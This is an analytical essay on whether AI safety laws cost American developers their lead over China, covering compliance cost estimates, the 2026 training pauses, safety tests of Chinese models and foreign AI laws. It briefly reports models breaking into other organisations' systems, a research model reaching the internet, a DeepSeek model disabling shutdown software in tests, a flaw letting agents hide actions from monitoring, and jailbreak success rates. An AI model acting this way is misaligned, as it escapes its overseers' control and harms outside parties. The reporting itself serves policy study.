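Supporters of looser safety requirements want to speed up American developers, which can only work if the requirements are slowing them down. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that they do so by much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the safety laws under serious discussion would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a frontier model.

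### From $25 million to five days

Alexander looks at laws in California and New York and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. All three would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and report dangerous results to the government.

He bases his estimate of testing costs on guesses at the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that already run similar tests, METR ($5 million) and Apollo Research ($15 million), and allows $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People he asked at AI laboratories said that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent instead. He adds another 1 per cent for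 what campaigners may want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With costs 2 per cent higher in total, an American advantage in computing power of 10 to one would fall to about 9.8 to one.

If computing power for frontier training grows 4.2-fold a year, as in the earlier projections, the extra cost converts into time as follows.

| Increase in the cost of compute | American lead lost |
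|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 days |
| 2% | 5 days |
| 10% | 3.5 weeks |
| 100% | 6 months |

Alexander compares this with the Institute for Progress projections, in which selling Blackwell chips to China cuts the American advantage from about 30-fold to 1.7-fold. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because a year of more moderate sales would have shortened the American lead by only about half a year once existing chips are counted. But a safety law would still have to double the cost of training to shorten the lead by as much. Even 100,000 H200s reaching China would shorten it by about two weeks, nearly three times the effect of a 2 per cent increase in training costs.

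Alexander's percentage depends heavily on the cost of the training run. If a run cost $1 billion, $25 million of testing would be 2.5 per cent of it. An older estimate, in Wilson's *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024), gives a similar share with much smaller sums. It puts the cost of a good set of pre-release tests at $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of the training cost of Google's Gemini and 0.3 per cent of GPT-4's. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Alexander sympathises with the safety movement. Neither estimate of testing costs comes from a developer's accounts.

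### What a percentage leaves out

A share of training costs is a poor measure of delay. Suppose government testers spend 30 days on a finished model, the maximum under the voluntary arrangement of June 2026. The company pays very little, but its customers wait 30 days, six times the five days in the table. It is less clear how much progress the company loses, because its engineers can use the finished model and start on the next one in the meantime. Delays mainly reduce revenue if they come after a model is finished, but they slow progress if they hold up training.

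The costs of staff and legal risk are just as hard to estimate. Engineers who understand how a company's newest model behaves are harder to find than chips are to buy, and some of them would have to work on compliance. The company's lawyers may also hold back a model because they can't tell what a new law means, even if the company is never fined. Alexander's 1 per cent is supposed to cover staff and delay, but it is an informal guess from people he doesn't name.

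Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, but his main objection is that evaluators and lawyers slow down everyone around them. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, and Krishnan believes it slows the business by far more than that. He doesn't estimate how much more, and those lawyers deal with many things besides safety. He concedes that Facebook presumably considers the slowdown worthwhile.

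His objection matters because slower research puts a developer further behind every year. A developer that always pays 2 per cent more for compute stays about five days behind where it would have been, while one whose research runs 5 per cent slower is 18 days behind after one year and 55 after three.

After its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. OpenAI said this adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute (computing power for running models) that it monitors (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). This overhead would shorten the lead by six or seven weeks if it applied to all of OpenAI's compute, or by 12 days if it applied to a quarter. OpenAI also said that moving its research into more secure environments had caused significant costs and delays.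 These burdens look much heavier than 1 per cent, but OpenAI chose to take them on.

### Whether burdens accumulate

Alexander concedes that his estimate could be off by a factor of ten, and that ten such burdens might follow one another. Ten burdens of 10 per cent each would double the cost of training and delay it by six months, nearly as long as the seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models. Krishnan thinks regulation does tend to grow like this, citing banking after 2008 and aviation after the attacks of September 2001. Alexander also uses aviation, but to make a different and compatible argument that governments overreact after a disaster, so modest rules that prevent one may save the industry from harsher rules later.

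The kind of rule probably matters more than the number of rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months for a compulsory security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the assessment within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. A six-month wait for every American release would be a serious handicap, but the state laws require nothing like it.

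Alexander worries more about laws on the use of AI. Colorado's 2024 act requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year and to offer appeals. He thinks such rules burden thousands of small organisations that can't easily bear them. He also thinks China hopes to win by putting AI to work faster rather than by building better models. Krishnan doubts that China will keep to this plan. Beijing has moved capital quickly before when it saw a strategic opening, and DeepSeek's founder says he believes in superintelligence.

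### How much a short lead is worth

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing. He says that dropping safety rules to win makes sense only if three things are true:

- a burst of speed produces a lasting lead;
- the rules slow developers down enough to matter;
- getting there first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

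He rejects all three. In his view, each country that drops its rules for fear of the other exposes itself to dangerous systems and gains no lasting advantage, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation.

On the first point, he cites Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. He attributes such convergence to open-weight releases, researchers who change employers and the falling price of computing. The end date suits his argument because it comes just after DeepSeek released R1, when the lag was shortest according to one analysis of open-weight models. But the longer lags measured since then are still only months, so he is right that a lead needs constant renewal.

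His evidence that rules impose little burden comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, and it cut the time needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that good administration reduces the burden of rules, but not that the remaining burden is negligible. A review of 9.9 months would be longer than the average Chinese lag, so an AI regulator as fast as today's drug regulator could still keep American models off the market until Chinese ones had caught up.

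The third point depends on what a country could do with a few months' lead. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive. Krishnan describes a future in which AI begins to improve itself, the race is close and the loser never recovers, so such a lead would be decisive. He doesn't claim to know how likely this is. He lists five uncertainties, including how fast AI takes off and how quickly China catches up, and gives each four possible settings, for a total of 1,024 possible futures. He then asked Anthropic's model Claude to assign probabilities to them, and warns readers not to treat the results as accurate.

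Abiri's evidence of short leads also supports Krishnan's argument, since five days is 2 per cent of a seven-month lead but a sixth of a one-month lead. Still, a five-day delay changes who finishes first only if the two sides would otherwise have finished within five days of each other. The gap on Epoch AI's general index has been at least four months since 2023, so a delay of the size Alexander estimates would not have changed who was ahead, though a six-month delay sometimes would have.

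### The pauses of 2026

American developers stopped some of their work for safety reasons several times in 2026, which gives actual delays to compare with the Chinese lag.

| Pause | Length | Share of a seven-month lag | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | 7% | Hugging Face attack; early signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| Anthropic, summer: high-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unclear | Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests |
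| OpenAI, September: training of its most capable models | 11 days | 5% | A research model reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 20% | Higher safety standard, no incident |

The two-week figure understates what OpenAI lost in the summer. Much of its work on a model called Astra was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. The length of the September pause comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Anthropic has restarted most of the training it stopped in the summer but was still checking some high-risk environments at the end of August, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

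OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models. OpenAI therefore went without a replacement for about ten weeks at most.

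Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his company's six-week delay "very substantial". He reasoned that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Six weeks is more than eight times the delay a 2 per cent burden would cause. It may also understate the slowdown, because Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). But smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay.

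The American lead depends on the best American model, so a pause by one company sets the country back less than it sets back the company. Anthropic kept releasing models while OpenAI was pausing. Anthropic's own delay will make it lose ground mainly to OpenAI and Google.

There is no sign so far that Chinese developers gained from the pauses. Estimates made in October and November still put their lag at about six to nine months. But it is too early to tell, because a model that starts pretraining in January instead of November will probably not reach customers until well into 2027. Any reduction in the lag would show up then.

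### Incidents, rivals and company rules

No law required these pauses, so looser laws could not have prevented them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the industry would have to agree on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

The pauses also show that accidents delay development. OpenAI halted training twice, for a total of 25 days, so a safety law that delayed the company by five days a year would cause no net delay if it prevented a fifth of that loss. It is doubtful that testing laws would have prevented that much, and rules on containment would have been more useful. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so a law that required more hacking tests without secure places to run them might have caused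 more incidents.

Competition also weakens companies' own safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American, so the change is not evidence that Chinese competition in particular caused it.

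In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having done everything it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and that its current policy set thresholds for the fourth level.

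Dropping the promise did not end Anthropic's caution. The company paused in November even though there had been no incident and rivals were close behind. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei has concluded that only a law would make every company comply. A law binding all American developers equally would remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival, but not to a Chinese one.

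### How looser rules could help foreign developers

Safety rules may protect the American lead if they make models harder to steal. Alexander points out that California's law, which he calls the strictest on AI cybersecurity, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased model weights. As he presents it, the law sets no minimum standard for that security. Krishnan replies that companies already protect weights worth billions of dollars, and that theft doesn't seem to drive Chinese progress.

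Recent events suggest that companies don't protect themselves as well as Krishnan assumes. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve security for the weights, and it has since fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. None of this is evidence that China has stolen a frontier model, and nobody has shown that any developer relaxed its security after Trump revoked the federal reporting rules.

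Even a small risk of theft could justify a short delay to prevent it. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model would close a seven-month gap at once, at least until the next American release. A security rule that delayed American developers by five days would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a theft by a little over 2 percentage points. This calculation leaves out what the thief would still lack, including enough chips to serve many users and the knowledge to train a successor.

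Alexander expects a larger benefit from chips that report their location. Safety campaigners want these chips for monitoring a future treaty, but they would also be harder to smuggle. The Institute for Progress projects that ending smuggling would raise the American advantage in newly added computing power from about 12-fold to 31-fold. That is equivalent to eight months of lead, though less when existing chips are counted, and far outweighs the 1 per cent Alexander allows for the cost of safety requirements. Chipmakers would also bear part of the burden instead of AI developers.

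Looser rules could also help foreign developers by giving them better American models to copy sooner. There is fairly good evidence that such copying happens, but no study has measured how much an earlier American release speeds up a foreign one. Small rule changes must have little effect, because if lighter rules bring an American model out five days earlier, foreign developers can start copying it five days earlier, and the gap between the countries hardly changes.

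Longer delays would be more informative. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and the training of its next one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If Chinese developers learn a lot from Claude's outputs, their progress should slow in 2027 on the tasks that Claude does best. But they can still copy GPT-6.2 Astra, so any slowdown may be small.

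## Safety tests and safety practice of foreign developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral publish much less about safety than the leading American developers do, and their models have mostly done worse in safety tests. But test results are weak evidence of how carefully a developer checked a model before release. Test results and pre-release checks both matter less once anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

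### How the models behave under test

The starkest comparison, now more than a year old, is CAISI's September 2025 test of three DeepSeek models against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also gave malicious instructions to AI agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulation.

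The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that skilled attackers still get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts, so the 8 per cent doesn't mean that American safeguards hold against a determined attacker.

Later Chinese models have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly known attack could hijack agents built on the model. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It also refused most of 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

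However, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on browser software but stated no harmful purpose. A criminal could therefore get help by not mentioning the crime. The model also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured only whether and how fully it answered, not whether the answers were correct.

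The set-up favoured the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with the filters that their developers add for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no extra filters, as someone who had downloaded it would. This fairly compares what a user can get from each product, but it does not show how much worse Z.ai trained the model itself. Z.ai's online service might refuse more requests.

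In July 2026, Britain's and America's testing bodies found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to compare the models' full capabilities, so the results can't be used to compare how often the models refuse.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and the 2025 report suited the department's politics. The commerce secretary said it made clear that "American AI dominates". Critics have also complained about delays. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department lead on AI diplomacy recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the department for months. Officials can shape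 the public record by choosing when to publish, though the complaint doesn't cast doubt on the measurements.

Chinese testers have found some of the same weaknesses. A state-affiliated Chinese think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests in which it was warned of imminent shutdown. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones on blackmail.

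Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. It warned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Fangcun's chief executive told the state newspaper Global Times that the problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). Fangcun also plans products that address these problems, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

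Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, runs the broadest Chinese effort. Its platform, described in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, started in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of human control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold. A change of method may explain part of the rise, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform a few weeks earlier.

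### What developers do before release

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results available by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

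The low percentage exaggerates the problem. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a company's test results for its main model to the model's other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its flagship thoroughly and released nine smaller versions would score 10 per cent. Companies may also test in private. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers, which also release many small models. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

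DeepSeek says that it carries out safety assessments and has testers attack its models throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the results. *ChinAI #351* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited companies to register models for safety tests in June and July 2026 and planned to publicise the results. Registration is voluntary, so the most careless companies can avoid the tests.

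A safety framework is a developer's published plan that states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that the five American-owned companies had frameworks and the four foreign ones did not. The table gives some of the index's grades, with overall scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

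| Developer | Home country | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | B− | C+ | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | D− | D+ | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | C− | F | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | C− | F | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | F | D− | D | 0.65 |
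| DeepSeek | China | D− | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | 0.33 |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI in the column for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents. However, reviewers found almost nothing to assess in Z.ai's and Alibaba's testing for severe risks. The two companies' models therefore behave better than their published practice suggests.

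Mistral came last. Its models did poorly on safety benchmarks, and the reviewers said its leaders downplay and sometimes dismiss the risks of frontier AI. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a framework. Two other foreign signatories, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea, did publish one.

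China has at least one published risk management framework, though none of the three Chinese companies in the index wrote it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, developed it with Concordia AI. Developers are supposed to add safeguards when a model crosses a "yellow line" and suspend development or deployment when it crosses a "red line". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) presents the laboratory's updated risk assessment.

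The index partly measures openness, because seven outside experts graded mostly public documents, and the institute admits it can't easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. These choices may lower the foreign companies' scores, but they can't explain why none of the four had a framework.

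### How they release their models

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all published the weights of their leading 2026 models. CAISI notes that anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards, for instance by altering the parameters that make it refuse. Its tests of GLM-5.2 therefore show the least a criminal could get from the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights even after the British and American testers had reported that its safeguards did not stop attacks.

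A developer that keeps its weights private can correct a mistake after releasing a model. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, and Concordia AI reported in October that Kimi had curbed cyber attacks. Moonshot can make changes on its own service, but it can't change the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

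Fangcun's chief executive defends open release on safety grounds. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model much more closely than a closed one, so they may find faults the developer missed. This helps most when a fault can be fixed before many people depend on the model, and less when the model has a dangerous ability, because criminals get access to it at the same time as researchers.

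### Whether a shortage of chips makes developers less safe

Chip scarcity could leave a developer with too little computing power for safety tests, though this is unlikely for simple tests. Giving a model each of CAISI's 30 hacking requests once without a jailbreak and once with each of 30 jailbreaks produces 930 answers. If each answer ran to 5,000 tokens, a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take one H100 a little over an hour at a tenth of its peak speed. By comparison, training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip hours.

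Long tests of agents need more computing power, but staff and money are probably the tighter limits. Scott Alexander's figure of $25 million for a year of testing at an American company would have been 24 per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million.

If continuous monitoring added 20 per cent to all the computing power that a developer uses to run its models, as OpenAI reported for the part it monitors, the developer could serve about a sixth fewer users with the same chips. That loss would matter more to a company that already turns customers away than it does to OpenAI. There seems to be no public record of how much computing power any Chinese developer uses for safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shortage of chips has reduced it.

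A chip shortage might also encourage developers to release open weights. A developer that can't serve many users can publish its weights and let others run the model on their own chips. DeepSeek had to restrict its service after it released R1, which supports the idea that chips limited its reach, but it had already published the weights by then.

Chinese developers had reasons besides the chip shortage to publish model weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's open-weight Llama model after ChatGPT appeared, so the industry used open weights from early on. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* adds that open release spreads the use of Chinese technology around the world and may earn goodwill. Mistral, which can buy all the American chips it can afford, also publishes weights. A shortage may strengthen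 the case for open release in China, but these developers might well have chosen it anyway.

The November rule on renting chips abroad may provide a test of whether chip scarcity leads Chinese developers to publish their best models. If it does, they should publish more of them once the rule's grace period ends in February 2027. China's new controls on AI exports could hide the effect, although Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight release.

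Distillation saves computing power, but it could also lose safeguards. A developer that trains on another model's answers doesn't copy the separate filters that block dangerous requests, and it may discard refusals because they are useless as training examples. There is only slight evidence that this weakens safeguards in practice. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying, but not Z.ai, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models it tested. Distillation could explain the difference, but a simpler explanation is that Z.ai may have put more effort into training its model to refuse. A researcher could settle the matter by distilling a well-guarded model and comparing what the original and the copy refuse. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a Chinese frontier model.

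The evidence that a shortage of chips delays dangerous abilities is stronger. ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. CAISI scores GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A model that agrees to help with an attack does little harm if it can't build one. Chip controls might account for two weeks to six months of the Chinese lag, by the rough calculation in an earlier section.

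But that delay only protects people who use it to prepare. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Once Z.ai published the weights, anyone could have that ability without Anthropic's safeguards. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's most advanced hacking abilities become available through published weights. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the warning is based on UK AISI's own measurements. CNAS (2026) therefore argues that officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are.

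Foreign models' lower capability reduces the risk they pose, while their weaker safeguards increase it, and the net effect changes over time. A lag of four to seven months is more useful if software companies spend it fixing the flaws that American models can already find.

### Safety before and after policy changes

If better chips made developers more careful, their safety practice should improve after they obtain them. Three Chinese developers allow a rough check:

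- DeepSeek apparently moved to Blackwell chips for its V4 models. Fangcun later found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models, with no known change of chips in between.
- Moonshot switched to Blackwell before it released Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop cyber attacks. It added curbs about three months later.
- Z.ai apparently kept using the older Hopper chips. It released GLM-5.3 in stages in the late summer of 2026, a more cautious practice if it used the time to look for problems.

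The timing of these improvements doesn't match the changes in chip supply, but three companies are too few to rule out an effect. Nobody ran the same safety test on each company's models before and after the switch. CAISI's 94 per cent for R1-0528 and Fangcun's shutdown results measure different things, so they can't show how much DeepSeek improved.

The Future of Life Institute's grades compare developers more uniformly, but they are not a better comparison. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.ai from D to D−, while Alibaba stayed at D−. When the institute collected its evidence, Beijing was blocking imports of the H200s that Washington had approved, so Chinese developers had gained almost nothing from the approval. xAI, an American company not affected by this block, also fell from D to F. The institute had also added two indicators, so some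 grades may have changed even where safety practice did not.

An effect of looser American safety rules is even harder to find. Trump revoked the federal reporting requirements in January 2025, and according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause development. The four foreign companies had no published safety frameworks before these changes and have published none since, so the absence of frameworks is not evidence that they followed the American example. The American changes could still have discouraged them from writing any.

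Several Chinese companies have become more cautious since then. Within two months in the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported the staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Kimi's curbs on cyber attacks. Companies imitating looser American rules would be expected to do the opposite. However, the changes followed a summer in which American models broke into other organisations' systems and testers criticised Chinese models. Chinese officials also published a new safety framework that September. Any of these could have prompted the changes, and some of the companies may have planned them earlier.

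Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of chip export policy or of safety rules. The five American-owned companies in the index average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the American scores range over 2 points. xAI scores below Z.ai and Alibaba even though it can buy the best chips and operates under the same American rules as Anthropic. Mistral can also buy those chips and works under European law, yet it comes last. These companies differ at least as much in their founders' beliefs, their customers' demands and their money for safety staff as in their access to chips.

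SemiAnalysis recorded the release date of every model in its survey, so a researcher could compare how often Chinese companies published safety results before and after each American decision. But there are only 31 results in almost six years, so a change would have to be very large to be informative.

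## Safety laws and talks abroad since the United States loosened its rules

Since President Trump revoked the federal reporting requirements in January 2025, the EU and South Korea have brought into force duties for developers of the most powerful models. If governments were copying the looser American rules, foreign safety laws should have weakened over that period and officials should sometimes have given American policy as a reason, but only Britain comes close to fitting that description.

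| Place | Main changes since January 2025 | Duties on severe risks | Main official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Labels on AI-made content (September 2025); rules on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Little change | Protecting users and public order |
| EU | Duties on general-purpose models (August 2025), enforceable a year later; duties on high-risk uses postponed | Stronger | For the delay, late technical standards and the cost to business |
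| South Korea | AI Basic Act in force (January 2026), with no fines for at least a year | Stronger on paper | For the grace period, time for companies to prepare |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025), with no penalties | Almost none | Low use of AI and public unease about it |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI bill | None in law | Time to refine the proposals |

### The European delay

The rules the EU has delayed suggest that it is not imitating the United States. They cover "high-risk" systems, which the EU's AI Act defines by what they are used for, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. Companies that supply or use such systems now have until December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than planned, or until August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

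The delay did not affect the part of the Act that covers frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the developer of such a model must assess the risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Trump had revoked rules for the developers of the largest models, so a government copying him would have loosened this part of the Act first.

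When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. It also wanted to cut the cost of regulation. That concern predates Trump's second term. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness criticised the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including those of Mistral, Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They got a shorter delay for high-risk uses and no delay for general-purpose models.

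The United States also put pressure on Europe. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President Vance warned European leaders against excessive regulation of AI. The same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. It said it saw no prospect of agreement, and the commissioner for technology denied giving in to Washington. Officials must have drafted the announcement before Vance spoke, though they could easily have guessed what he would say.

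### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain offers the best evidence of another country imitating the US. In July 2024 its new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it has still not introduced a bill. The Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Ministers said publicly only that they were still working on their proposals. A dispute over whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work later gave them another reason to wait. The US probably affected the timing, but it's much less clear that Britain would have a law by now if Trump had kept Biden's rules.

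South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Trump took office, so the vote is not evidence about his influence. The government later applied the Act's safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, by then revoked, and in California's law. If Korean officials took the number from either, they were copying stricter American rules. Their decision not to impose fines for at least a year could reflect ordinary concern for business as easily as American influence.

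Japan's law mainly promotes AI. It asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate abuses and give advice but can't impose fines. An official panel had already proposed this light approach in a December 2024 draft report, so Trump's decision can't explain it either.

Chip controls may affect which models the European and Korean laws cover. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with slightly less computing power than the EU's threshold and about a tenth of South Korea's. Later training may have taken the model over the EU threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it. But if a shortage of chips keeps Chinese training runs small, laws that use computing power as the measure of danger will tend to cover American models but not Chinese ones that are nearly as capable.

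The reasons governments give for weakening a law are poor evidence of their motives, because no government likes to admit that it gave in to foreign pressure. The rules they chose to weaken are better evidence, and in Europe that choice points to domestic concerns about cost. Comparing existing laws can't show which laws governments would have written if the United States had set a stricter example. Japan and Britain are the countries that would most likely have written such laws.

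### Whether China regulates, and what it regulates

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that China has regulated AI for years. They are responding to American opponents of regulation, who often argue that China can't or won't restrain its developers, so American rules would only give China the lead. China's rules on recommendation algorithms date from 2021, on synthetic media from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a model to the Chinese public. More than 700 models had completed the registration by the end of 2025.

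This disproves the claim that China can't regulate AI. It says less about severe risks, because the Chinese rules are mostly about content and the treatment of users:

- The technical standard behind the security assessment lists 31 risks, mainly forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of commercial or personal rights.
- The labelling rules of September 2025 help people to recognise text, images and sound made by AI.
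- The rules of July 2026 cover services that imitate a human companion. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 dealt largely with emotional dependence, self-harm and the protection of children.
- An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but sets no test that a frontier model must pass.

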